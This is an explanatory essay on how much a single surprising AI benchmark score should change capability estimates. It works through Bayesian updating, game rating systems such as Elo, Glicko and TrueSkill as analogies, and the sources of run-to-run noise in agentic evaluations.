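# How much one surprising evaluation result should change beliefs about an AI model's capabilities

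## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

In an evaluation of an AI model, a developer or an outside group gives the model a set of tasks, marks the answers and reports the share it solved. A set of tasks that many groups use is called a benchmark. People who follow the field usually form an expectation beforehand, based on earlier models and the recent pace of progress, and results often differ from what they expected. Suppose forecasters expected a new model to solve 40% of a benchmark and it solves 52%. They could stay at 40% and call the result a fluke, or they could adopt 52% and ignore their earlier estimate. Most would choose a number in between, and the question is how far from 40% they should move.

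The answer depends mainly on how sure the forecasters were of their 40% estimate and how far off the 52% result could be for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Both can be expressed as numbers, and a short formula then gives how much the forecasters should change their estimate.

### Score and capability

The 52% is a score, the share of tasks the model solved in one evaluation. Forecasters care about the model's capability, meaning what it can do under stated conditions. Nobody observes a capability directly. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that people often present benchmark results as measurements when they are inferences, and that every such inference rests on some theory of what being capable means.

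The simplest theory, classical test theory, comes from testing people. It treats an observed score as a true score plus a random error that averages out to zero over many repetitions. Jo and Wilson think this is too optimistic for AI systems, because a change in the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings or the surrounding context can push a model's performance consistently in one direction. They therefore add a separate term for each of these shifts. Repeating the same evaluation with the same prompt averages away the random error but does not reduce the shift.

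Definitions of capability vary. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar tasks, so it can't be inferred from a single answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, so the score is an estimate of the underlying skill. These accounts are similar enough for deciding how much to update beliefs. For convenience, capability here means the share of tasks the model would solve if testers could repeat the evaluation endlessly, with fresh tasks of the same kind and every reasonable prompt, which puts it on the same scale as the score.

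Twelve points in the middle of a benchmark's range provide a different amount of evidence about general ability than twelve points near the top. The forum post *a benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy model that converts scores on a hard mathematics benchmark into the Epoch Capability Index, a common scale for many benchmarks. A score of 50% determines the index to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% determines it only to within about 4, because nearly all the tasks are then too easy to distinguish between strong models.

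### Bayes' rule

Forecasters' beliefs about a capability before they see a result are their prior, and their beliefs afterwards are their posterior. Both are ranges, with some values more credible than others. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) summarizes the rule as "conditional probability = unconditional probability × predictive power". To apply it, forecasters multiply the prior credibility of each value the capability might have by how well that value predicted the result, then rescale so that the total is again 100%.

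The opening example shows how this works if we assume a prior of 40 ± 5 points and test noise of ± 5. Each ± is one standard deviation, so on the usual bell-shaped curve the truth lies within that distance of the estimate about two times in three. We can compare three candidate values for the capability: 40, 46 and 52.

- Before the result, 46 is about 0.49 times as credible as 40, and 52 only about 0.06 times.
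- A capability of 52 predicts a score of 52 best. A capability of 46 predicts it 0.49 times as well, and a capability of 40 only 0.06 times.
- The products are 0.06 for 40, 0.24 for 46 and 0.06 for 52.

So 46 comes out about four times as credible as either the old expectation or the new score. It was neither the favourite beforehand nor the best fit to the data, but it is the value that does tolerably on both counts. (With only two hypotheses in play, the whole comparison reduces to one number, the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the result is under one than under the other.)

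### Counting successes and failures

When each attempt at a task either succeeds or fails, the arithmetic for updating beliefs about the success rate is easy. A Beta prior describes those beliefs with two numbers, a and b, which work like an imaginary track record of a successes and b failures. The estimated success rate is a/(a + b). Each real success adds one to a, and each real failure adds one to b.

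Two evaluators can both think a model solves a certain kind of task 10% of the time but have different amounts of evidence. The first has little to go on and starts from Beta(1,9), while the second has seen a lot of closely related evidence and starts from Beta(10,90). If the model then solves one such task, the first evaluator's estimate rises to 2/11, or 18%, and the second's rises to 11/101, or 10.9%. The first estimate moves about nine times as far, so updating a 10% forecast requires knowing how much evidence is behind it. An evaluator with no view can start from Beta(1,1), which spreads belief evenly from 0 to 100%, and a single success then raises the estimate from 50% to 67%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which applies this kind of estimate to language models, allows either an even prior or one based on earlier evidence.

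After n attempts, the estimate gives weight n/(a + b + n) to the new data and the rest to the Beta(a, b) prior. *Chapter 4 Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses* of the online statistics textbook *Bayes Rules!* has an example with films that pass or fail a test. An optimist starts with a Beta(14,1) prior, expecting 93% of films to pass. The estimate falls to 71% if 6 of 13 films pass, and to 53% if 46 of 99 pass, which is nearly the same rate.

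*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) gives a rough idea of how large a + b should be for a real AI system. The researchers had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 read the name of an AI system, a few public facts and some sample questions, then guess the system's accuracy on a benchmark before seeing any graded answers. On 277 cases, the guess was about as accurate as an estimate from four of the system's own answers, though the 90% interval runs from 0 to 10. On 400 further cases, it was as accurate as an estimate from eight answers. Their predictor pulls the guess partway toward 50% and then counts it as four answers. If the adjusted guess is 70% and the system then gets one of three questions right, the prediction drops to (1 + 2.8)/7, or 54%.

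That is a weak prior, and in their simulations the predictor's starting point hardly mattered after about seven answers. But when they started it from the system's true accuracy, the error rose at first because the predictor gave the first few answers too much weight. Anyone who starts from a good forecast and reacts strongly to the first results runs the same risk. New systems and tests are also harder to predict. On eight benchmarks released after Claude's training data ended, its guesses ranked systems little better than the systems' release dates did.

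The Beta update assumes that attempts are independent and share one underlying success rate. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, find that repeated evaluations often vary more than they would under these assumptions, especially when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. When they do, n answers carry less information than n independent ones would, so the estimate should move less than the formula implies.

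### Updating on a score

Most published results are percentages with some noise around them, and for these there is a rule with the same logic:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (result − old estimate)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

The variance is the square of the ± figure. The update weight, w, is the fraction of the gap between expectation and result that the estimate moves. Bayes Rules!'s *Chapter 5 Conjugate Families* derives the rule for a prior and noise that both follow bell curves. *Posterior mean* (2026), a short note on a statistics blog, describes the same result as an average of old belief and new data, each weighted by its precision, which is one divided by its variance.

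In the opening example, the prior variance and the noise variance are both 25, so w is 25/50, or one half. The estimate moves 6 points, half of the 12-point gap, to 46. If the testers had measured more carefully and reduced the noise to ± 3, w would be 25/34, or 0.74, and the estimate would move to about 49. The posterior spread is ± 3.5 points with the noisier test and ± 2.6 with the better one, and it becomes the starting uncertainty for the next result.

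The rule for scores and the Beta rule give nearly the same answer when both apply. In *Chapter 3 The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model* of Bayes Rules!, past polls put a candidate's support at 45 ± 5 points, written as Beta(45,55). A new poll of 50 voters then shows 60% support. The Beta rule counts successes and gives 75/150, or 50%. The noise in a poll of that size is about ± 7 points, so w in the rule for scores is roughly one third. Moving up from 45% by a third of the 15-point gap also gives 50%.

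### What makes a result surprising

A surprise should be measured against the uncertainty in both the forecast and the test. The combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the two variances, √(25 + 25), or 7.1 points. Miller combines the standard errors of two models' scores in the same way to decide whether the models really differ (a standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the value that endless repetition would give). The 52% score is 12 points from the prediction, which is 1.7 times the combined uncertainty. Comparing the gap with the test's noise of ± 5 alone would give 2.4 and make the result look more surprising than it is. If the prior and the noise estimate are right, a miss at least this large in either direction happens about one time in eleven, so people who follow dozens of releases a year should expect to see several.

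How surprising a result is and how far it should move the estimate are separate questions. In the table, the expectation stays at 40% and the result at 52%, and only the uncertainties change.

| Prior | Noise | Update weight | New estimate | Surprise, in combined units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ± 5 | ± 5 | 0.50 | 46.0% | 1.7 |
| ± 5 | ± 3 | 0.74 | 48.8% | 2.1 |
| ± 15 | ± 5 | 0.90 | 50.8% | 0.8 |
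| ± 2 | ± 5 | 0.14 | 41.7% | 2.2 |

A forecaster with a vague prior (± 15) is barely surprised by the result and moves their estimate almost all the way to it, while one with a firm prior (± 2) is the most surprised of the four and hardly changes their estimate. This is because a justified prior of ± 2 rests on much stronger evidence than one noisy test provides. People may not be justified in such confidence about a new AI model, and a string of results more than two units from their forecasts is good evidence that they are not.

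The noise figure has to cover everything that could change the score while the capability stays the same. There are three common sources. First, a model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, where a run is one complete attempt at a task or a whole benchmark. Second, the score depends on the prompt and the set-up, including the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Third, the benchmark contains only some of the tasks it could have included. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates noise in the model's answers from noise in the choice of questions, and counts the effect of prompt formatting as noise in the answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates all three sources.

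When the sources of error are independent, their variances add. Suppose repeated runs contribute ± 2 points, the prompt and set-up ± 3, and the choice of tasks ± 3.5. The total is then about ± 5, the figure in the opening example. If the testers repeat the evaluation until the noise between runs has practically vanished, the total only falls to ± 4.6, and the estimate moves from 46% to 46.5%. Mistaking the spread between runs for the whole error has a much larger effect. It puts the noise at ± 2, which raises the update weight to 0.86 and the estimate to over 50%.

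These numbers are illustrative, and the real ones can be bigger. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%, nearly as much as the whole surprise in the example. High costs make the noise harder to reduce. According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, a single agentic task can often cost hundreds of dollars to solve, which pushes evaluators toward small sets of tasks.

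The update weight stays the same however far the result is from the forecast, a weakness that matters most for the strangest results. The weight comes from a bell-shaped prior with a single peak, and some beliefs do not have that shape. A forecaster who thinks a new model is either a routine upgrade near 40% or a real leap near 55% should not average the two possibilities with the result. Bayes' rule still applies, but it mainly shifts belief from one peak to the other.

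The noise term also doesn't cover test faults, such as leaked answers or a broken scorer, which can raise or lower a score without any change in capability. Suppose the model in the example had scored 76%. The rule would still move the estimate by half the gap, to 58%. But that score is 5.1 combined units from the prediction, and if the prior and the noise were right, a miss that large would occur less than once in a million evaluations. Leaked answers and broken scorers are much more common than that, so it makes sense to inspect the test before moving the estimate at all.

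## How chess and game ratings set the size of an update

In chess and online games, a rating is an estimate of a player's skill, and each game is a noisy measurement of it. After each game, a formula sets how far both players' ratings move, without anyone inspecting how the game was played. The formula must therefore already contain its designers' beliefs about noise and prior uncertainty, so rating systems show how such beliefs affect the size of an update. A single upset, in which a player rated 1500 beats a player rated 1900, is enough to compare the systems.

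### Elo

The physicist Arpad Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, assumed that a player's performances scatter around an average level in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 200 points. Comparing two such curves gives the chance that one player outperforms the other. Most organisations now use a logistic curve instead, which has nearly the same shape and a simpler formula:

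E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

E is the expected score, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.76. The 400 in the formula is a convention, as the University at Buffalo's course notes for *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) explain. US chess already treated 200 points as the width of a "class" of players, and doubling that number gives a player one class above an opponent an expected score of roughly 0.75.

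The 1500 player is 400 points behind, so E is 1/(1 + 10), or 0.09. After the game the rating changes by

K × (S − E)

where S is the actual score and K is a constant. With K = 20, the upset is worth 20 × (1 − 0.09), or +18 points, and the loser drops by the same amount. Had the 1500 player lost as expected, they would have dropped about 2 points. A player whose rating is right gains and loses equally over many games.

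K sets how much weight a new result gets relative to earlier ones. Elo describes a value of 10 for the World Chess Federation (FIDE), whose players are more stable, and 32 for the US Chess Federation, where most tournaments last a weekend and skills vary widely. K does not depend on how much anyone knows about a player. The chess-site post *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2* gives the example of two players rated 1700, one who plays regularly and one who is back after years away. If K is 32, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16, regardless of which player wins. The statistician Mark Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, calls this equal treatment the Elo system's "fundamental weakness".

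Rating systems have handled new players in two ways. Under the rules Elo describes, the US federation rated players with fewer than 25 games from their results alone, by combining their percentage score with the average rating of their opponents. That formula has no finite answer for someone who has won every game, so rating a newcomer after a single win requires some prior belief. The other method lowers K in steps as a player gains experience. Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System*, attribute to major online chess systems a schedule in which K starts at 60 and falls to 30 and then 16.

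The same researchers tried twelve such schedules on 4.6 million online games of Ludo, a dice game, and the choice hardly mattered. F1, a measure of predictive accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, stayed between 0.548 and 0.554. This is weak evidence that K is unimportant in general, because luck plays a large part in Ludo and F1 only measures whether the predicted winner was right, not whether the stated probabilities were. The result does suggest that a better K cannot make up for single results that carry little information.

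A fixed K also ignores luck. Chakraborty, Maitra and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Skill Ratings to Luck-Based Hidden-Information Games*, argue that the usual formula exaggerates short-term swings in the card game rummy, where a bad opening hand can decide the result. They use the players' final scores instead of wins and losses, and compare each score with a benchmark that accounts for the rating gap and the quality of the two opening hands. Anyone who can measure a source of luck can remove its effect from the surprise before updating.

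### Glicko

Glickman (1999), in *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments*, developed a method that tracks uncertainty and is still fast enough for pools of tens of thousands of players. In the resulting system, Glicko, each player has a rating and a rating deviation, or RD, which is the standard deviation of the belief about their skill. A complete newcomer usually starts with an RD of 350. Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, restates the formulas. For one game, with q = ln(10)/400 = 0.00576, they are:

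1. Discount for an uncertain opponent: g = 1/√(1 + 3q² × (opponent's RD)²/π²)
2. Expected score: E = 1/(1 + 10^(g × (opponent's rating − own rating)/400))
3. Noise variance of the game: d² = 1/(q²g²E(1 − E))
4. New deviation: RD′ = 1/√(1/RD² + 1/d²)
5. Change in rating: RD′² × q × g × (S − E)

Suppose the rating of the 1900 player in the upset is well established, with an RD of 50. The first three steps, which don't use the winner's own RD, give g = 0.988, E = 0.093 and d = 605 points.

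If the winner is a newcomer with an RD of 350, the fourth step gives a new RD of 303, and the rating change is 303² × 0.00576 × 0.988 × 0.907, or +473. If the winner instead has a long record and an RD of 50, the new RD is 49.8 and the rating change is +13. The same win against the same opponent raises the newcomer's rating 37 times as much as the established player's.

Glicko's rule applies the update weight from the previous section in another form. Multiplying out the steps shows that Glicko treats the win as a measurement 1,886 points above the old rating, with noise of ± 605. The weight is RD²/(RD² + d²), which is 0.25 for the newcomer and 0.007 for the established player. Against this opponent, an Elo K of 20 matches a Glicko RD of about 60, so a federation that fixes K at 20 treats every member's rating as accurate to within about 60 points, no matter how many games the member has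 played.

The newcomer's +473 is too large, since it puts them at 1973, above the player they just beat. Glicko approximates Bayes' rule in a single step to save computing time, and the approximation is poor when a player with a very uncertain rating gets a very unexpected result. The full calculation, done numerically with the same prior and logistic curve, gives +369. For the player with an RD of 50, both methods give +13.

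The new RD depends on the opponent and not on the result, so the newcomer's RD falls from 350 to 303 whether they win or lose. Against an equally rated opponent, at 1500 and also with an RD of 50, the newcomer's RD would have fallen further, to 248, and about 49 such games would bring it down to 50. Games provide the most information when both results are likely, for the same reason that a benchmark provides little information about a model that solves nearly all of it.

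A player's RD grows while they stay away. At the end of each rating period, the system replaces RD with √(RD² + c²), up to a maximum of 350, where c reflects how fast skills drift. If a federation thinks a player with an RD of 50 should count as a newcomer again after 30 periods without a game, c is 63. That player's RD rises to 81 after one missed period and to 150 after five.

Under Elo, the 1900 player loses 18 points whether the 1500-rated winner is a newcomer or an established player. Under Glicko, the 1900 player loses only 8 points to a newcomer, because the newcomer may have been much better than 1500 all along.

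### Reacting to surprise itself

When a player with a long record improves, their Glicko rating lags behind because their RD is small and each strong result counts for little. Glickman (2001), in *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances*, points out that models with a fixed drift variance make no allowance for sudden changes. His model lets the variance vary, and Glicko-2 builds on it by giving each player a third number, the volatility σ, which measures how erratic their performance is.

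Glicko-2 works on a smaller scale, on which φ is RD/173.7 and v is the noise variance of the period's games. It computes Δ, the improvement that the results alone point to, and compares Δ² with φ² + v, the sum of the prior variance and the noise variance. This is the same yardstick for surprise as in the previous section. The new volatility is e^(x/2), where x solves

e^x × (Δ² − φ² − v − e^x) / (2(φ² + v + e^x)²) = (x − ln σ²)/τ²

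The left side is positive and pushes the volatility up when the results are more surprising than the known uncertainties can explain. The right side keeps the volatility near its old value, more firmly when the constant τ is small. The system then uses the new volatility to widen the prior to √(φ² + σ²) before applying the usual update. The official advice, repeated in the comments of gno.land's implementation, *glicko2.gno*, is to set τ between 0.3 and 1.2, since lower values prevent enormous rating changes after very improbable results.

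With a typical starting volatility of 0.06 and a τ of 0.5, volatility rises slowly. One win over the 1900 opponent raises the established player's volatility to 0.06001, and ten such wins in one period raise it only to 0.061.

A later variant, Glicko-Boost, adjusts ratings much faster. If a player's monthly total is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the expected total, the system increases the RD the player had before the month and rates the month again. In the worked example, a player rated 2075 with an RD of 120 scores 5½ out of 6 against opponents mostly rated about 200 points higher. The ordinary calculation raises the player's rating to 2265. Because the score is about 2.6 standard deviations better than expected, the system raises the starting RD to 153, and the final rating is 2330. Only good results trigger the boost, which makes sense if sudden improvement is more common in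 chess than sudden decline.

Both systems treat a very surprising result as evidence about the prior as well as the player's skill. The result suggests that the prior was too narrow, and a wider prior gives the result more weight. But Ebtekar and Liu (2021), in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, report that Glicko-2 can reward players for losing on purpose, and that Pokémon Go players exploited this. Erratic results raise a player's volatility, which makes later wins worth more.

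### TrueSkill

Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, describe the system Microsoft built for its Xbox Live gaming service. It handles teams and games with many players, but the version for two players is enough here. Each player has a mean skill μ and a standard deviation σ. In any one game they perform at a level that scatters around their skill in a bell curve with standard deviation β, and the better performance wins. If draws are impossible, the update runs as follows:

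1. Total uncertainty: c² = 2β² + (winner's σ)² + (loser's σ)²
2. Expected lead of the winner, in units of c: t = (winner's μ − loser's μ)/c
3. Correction functions: v = N(t)/Φ(t) and w = v × (v + t)
4. The winner's μ rises by (σ²/c) × v, and their σ² shrinks by the factor 1 − (σ²/c²) × w

N(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t, and Φ(t) is the share of its area to the left of t. A negative t means an upset. The loser's μ falls by the same rule, with their own σ. (When draws are possible, a margin reduces t in the two functions.)

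Setting β to 200, the spread in Elo's original bell curve, puts the upset on the chess scale. When a newcomer with σ = 350 beats the opponent with σ = 50, c is 453, t is −0.88 and v is 1.43. The newcomer's rating rises by 388 points and σ falls to 255. If the winner's σ were 50 instead, the rating would rise by 16 points.

| Winner's RD or σ | Elo, K = 20 | Glicko | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | +18 | +473 | +388 |
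| 200 | +18 | +186 | +188 |
| 100 | +18 | +50 | +59 |
| 50 | +18 | +13 | +16 |

The two systems that track uncertainty roughly agree, except for the newcomer, where Glicko's approximation overshoots.

Xbox Live used a different scale, on which everyone started at μ = 25 and σ = 8.3, with β set to half the starting σ. It showed players μ − 3σ, a skill level they very probably exceeded, so newcomers began at zero. Between games, the system could add a little variance to allow for drift in skill, as Glicko does.

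Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on test games of Halo 2 by counting how often each system predicted the wrong order of finish. In one-against-one games, the error was 32.4% for TrueSkill and 33.2% for Elo. In games between small teams, TrueSkill did slightly worse. The differences were larger when each system was tested on the games that the other had rated as closest. TrueSkill's error on those one-against-one games was 30.8%, compared with 40.6% for Elo. For two of the highest-rated players in another mode, TrueSkill's ratings reached the right level after about ten games, while Elo's approached it slowly.

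This fits the table. For players with long records, a sensible fixed K does about as well as fully tracking uncertainty. That may be why FIDE has kept Elo since 1970, even though newer systems seem superior according to Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. Tracking uncertainty helps most in a player's first few games, and a newly released AI model is always in that position.

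### Extreme upsets

Glicko and TrueSkill give similar updates for a 400-point upset, but they diverge as the rating gap grows. The next table varies only that gap, keeping the winner's uncertainty at 100 and the loser's at 50.

| Rating gap | Elo, K = 20 | Glicko | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +18 | +50 | +59 |
| 800 | +20 | +56 | +97 |
| 1600 | +20 | +57 | +179 |

In Elo, the surprise term, S − E, cannot exceed 1, so a single win can't raise a rating by more than K points. Glicko uses the same term and also has a ceiling, which is about 57 points for this player and grows with the square of the RD. TrueSkill has no ceiling, because v is close to −t for very large upsets, so doubling the gap nearly doubles the correction.

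The two curves give different updates because they assume different distributions of noise. A player who really is 1,600 points weaker wins about one game in 10,000 on the logistic curve, but about one in 130 million on the bell curve with β = 200. If flukes are as rare as the bell curve implies, the only plausible explanation for the win is that the ratings were wrong, and the further apart they were, the more wrong they must have been. The logistic curve has thicker tails, so a fluke remains a reasonable explanation however large the gap.

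Ebtekar and Liu call a rating system robust if it limits how far one result can move a rating, and they build this limit into Elo-MMR, a system for programming contests with thousands of entrants. They first estimate each entrant's performance on the day as the level at which their expected rank would equal their actual rank. With so many opponents this estimate is precise, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the performance was typical of the player. They model that uncertainty with logistic noise, which limits rating changes, and the limit is smaller for players whose results have been consistent. Ebtekar and Liu say that TrueSkill and the rating system of the contest site Codeforces are not robust in this sense.

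Chess also provides some support for thick tails. Elo used the bell curve but acknowledged that, in long series of measurements, large errors occur more often than the curve predicts.

The same choice determines how far the 76% score in the previous section should move the estimate from the 40% that forecasters had expected. With bell curves for both the prior and the noise, the estimate rose to 58%. If the noise is instead logistic with the same standard deviation, the most credible value is 49%, and no higher score would raise it further. If the noise is bell-shaped and the prior is logistic, because real leaps in capability happen more often than a bell curve allows, the most credible value is 67%. For the original score of 52%, the three answers are 46%, 47% and 45%, so the tails barely matter for an ordinary surprise.

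With AI models, the distributions of test error and true ability probably both have thick tails, because tests sometimes break and models sometimes make real leaps. If both distributions are logistic, every true score from about 50% to 66% is almost equally credible, and no formula can determine which is right.

### Where AI models fit the analogy

The most natural way to apply game ratings to AI evaluation is to treat each task as an opponent. A model wins by solving the task, and the task's rating is its difficulty. Contests with set problems already work this way. Ebtekar and Liu cite a rating model for academic olympiads in which the effect of a contestant's skill varies by problem. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates ability and difficulty together.

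The task's difficulty is also uncertain, and for a new benchmark it can be more uncertain than the model's skill. In Glicko, if the 1900-rated opponent has an RD of 350 instead of 50, the newcomer's gain from the upset drops from 473 points to 307. If a model whose skill is well known, with an RD of 50, beats the still uncertain task, the model gains only 8 points and the task's rating falls by 473. The less certain rating changes more, so when a familiar model solves an unfamiliar "hard" task, the task was most likely easier than it looked. Difficulty is most uncertain for tasks that no earlier model has solved. Like a player with a perfect record, they have no finite rating without a prior, and the earlier failures put only a lower limit on their difficulty.

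Human players improve and get rusty, so rating systems add variance over time. A model with released weights does not change, so under the same conditions its RD should only shrink. The simulated Ludo players of Maitra and colleagues are a close parallel. Seven programs with fixed strategies played 184,000 games, and the ratings predicted the winners with an F1 of 0.87, against about 0.55 for people. The researchers attribute the difference to the programs' consistency, but part of it may come from the length of the records, since each program played over 50,000 games and the average person played 29.

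Hosted products are less stable because a developer can change the instructions, tools or weights without changing the product's name. Their ratings should include a drift term, which makes old results count for less than recent ones.

A successor model can be treated as a new player whose prior starts from its parent's rating, plus the usual gain between versions, with a wider RD. If testers know the parent's rating to within 50 points and past gains have varied by ±120 around their average, the successor's RD is √(50² + 120²), or 130, and the upset in the worked example raises its rating by 83 points. Leaving out the average gain would be a mistake because new AI models have usually been better than their parents, whereas rating systems assume that a player is as likely to have got worse as better since the last game. A prior borrowed from other data can also mislead. *Ranking Reasoning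 LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) ranked models from one randomly sampled answer per question and used a separate answer, generated without randomness, as the prior. This reduced the variance by 16–52%, but it could distort the ranking when the two ways of answering disagreed.

All these systems describe skill with one number, which implies that a player who is better against one opponent is better against everyone. Models have uneven skills, so a surprising success in programming is weaker evidence about biology than about programming. An evaluator could keep a separate rating for each field and let results in one carry over partly to the others. If two skills are equally uncertain and correlate at 0.6, a result that raises the estimate of one by 50 points should raise the other by 30. With a single rating, all 50 would apply to both. Overly simple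 assumptions about skill can make ratings less accurate. Herbrich and colleagues suspect that TrueSkill lost its advantage in Halo 2's small-team games because most of them were capture-the-flag, where a team's strength is not simply the sum of its members' skills.

Glicko fits repeated attempts at the same task worst, because it counts two games against the same opponent as two independent pieces of evidence. If a model with an RD of 50 solves the same 1900-rated task ten times, the formula counts ten upsets and raises its rating by 121 points, instead of the 13 for a single success. But much of what made the first attempt succeed, such as having seen a similar problem in training, also helps in the other nine. Those nine show that the model can solve this task reliably, but they add little evidence about other tasks of the same difficulty. Hariri and colleagues sampled 80 attempts per model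 at each of 30 questions in each of four mathematics contests, which gives 2,400 results per model and contest but only 30 different opponents. According to *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012), models that account for such dependence between comparisons are more realistic than the standard ones, but numerical difficulties complicate their use.

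## How much a score moves when the same test is run again

Testers who give a model the same benchmark twice, with the same prompt and settings, usually get two different scores. This is the easiest kind of noise to measure, because testers only have to run the benchmark again. The scores typically differ by a point or two on a large benchmark, but on a small benchmark or a single long task, the difference can be big enough to produce a surprising result by itself.

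### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every next token, and the software running it normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make every run the same, although in theory it should. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handling many users groups their requests into batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model picks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus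 (2026) also name hardware-specific optimizations and the splitting of work across processors as causes.

Agents also vary between runs because their environment does not respond the same way each time. In *WatchPoint*, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) examined the logs of agents that built web applications at temperature 0. When a server was slow to start, an agent that queried it too early got an error and took a different path from then on. Some steps exceeded a 60-second limit in one run but not in another. The order of files in a directory listing also varied, which led agents to edit different files first.

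The model itself may also change between runs, since a provider can alter the build, load or routing behind a hosted model at any time (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026, *Identical Runs, Different Results*). Using another model as the judge adds noise too. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports that when a model judged the same recorded attempts three times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. When the attempts themselves were repeated, the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70.

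### How a small difference grows

A model rereads what it has written before adding each token, so once two runs differ by one token, their inputs differ too. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token. With the coding model DeepSWE-preview, the median pair first differed at the 5th token under the usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. Both are very early in attempts that are thousands of tokens long.

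In one pair of runs at temperature 0, another model, Qwen3-32B, had to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical in both runs. In one run it then wrote "Let me search", looked in only one file without confirming it was the right one, put the method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the other it wrote "Let me check", searched the whole directory, read the code more carefully and solved the task.

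Longer tasks leave more room for scores to vary between runs. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents operate real business software through a browser, mostly in tasks of more than 100 steps, and reset the software to the same state before each run. On a human-resources task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0, 6 and 19 of 28 points in three runs. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10. The researchers attribute these differences to early choices, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed operation. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unproductive approach may not have enough steps left to recover.

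These tasks were chosen as illustrations, and scores on most of the benchmark vary less between runs. For the four models tested repeatedly, taking the best of three attempts at each task raised the average score by only about 8 points.

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, traced where repeated runs first differ in a deployed agent that answers questions about product documentation. They asked it 739 questions ten times each. Among pairs of runs that ended in different answers, 44% first differed in how the agent searched. In 20%, the first difference was just the number of searches it launched at the start. Only 18% of the pairs followed the same steps until the agent wrote its answer.

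A benchmark's rules can enlarge these differences. In Web-Bench, which Yang and colleagues used, each project is a chain of 20 tasks, and an agent that fails one task twice forfeits the rest. On one project, the share of tasks solved fell from 50% to 0% between two runs with the same set-up.

### Ten runs of SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much of this variation remains in the total score of a large benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. In each of its 500 tasks, an agent must fix a reported problem in real software, and automated tests check the fix. The researchers tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with further training on coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, both at the temperature its developers recommend and at 0. Ten runs of each of the 12 configurations produced 60,000 attempts. The table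 gives the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
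| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best of the ten runs scored between 2.2 and 6.0 points higher than the worst, depending on the configuration. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. If two equally good agents each vary by that much and are run once, their scores will differ by more than 3 points about one time in six. A published gain of 2 or 3 points from one run may therefore be luck.

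The spread in scores was no smaller at temperature 0 in any of the six pairs, and it was larger in four. This is good evidence that temperature 0 does not eliminate the variation between runs, but not that it makes scores noisier, because a standard deviation from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter. Temperature 0 can also change the score a lot. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

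### Solved once or solved every time

A total score doesn't show how reliably the agent solves each task. Two other measures do. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, both averaged over the tasks. With a single attempt they are equal. If an agent has made m attempts at each task and c of them succeeded on a given task, the estimates are:

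pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k)/C(m, k)

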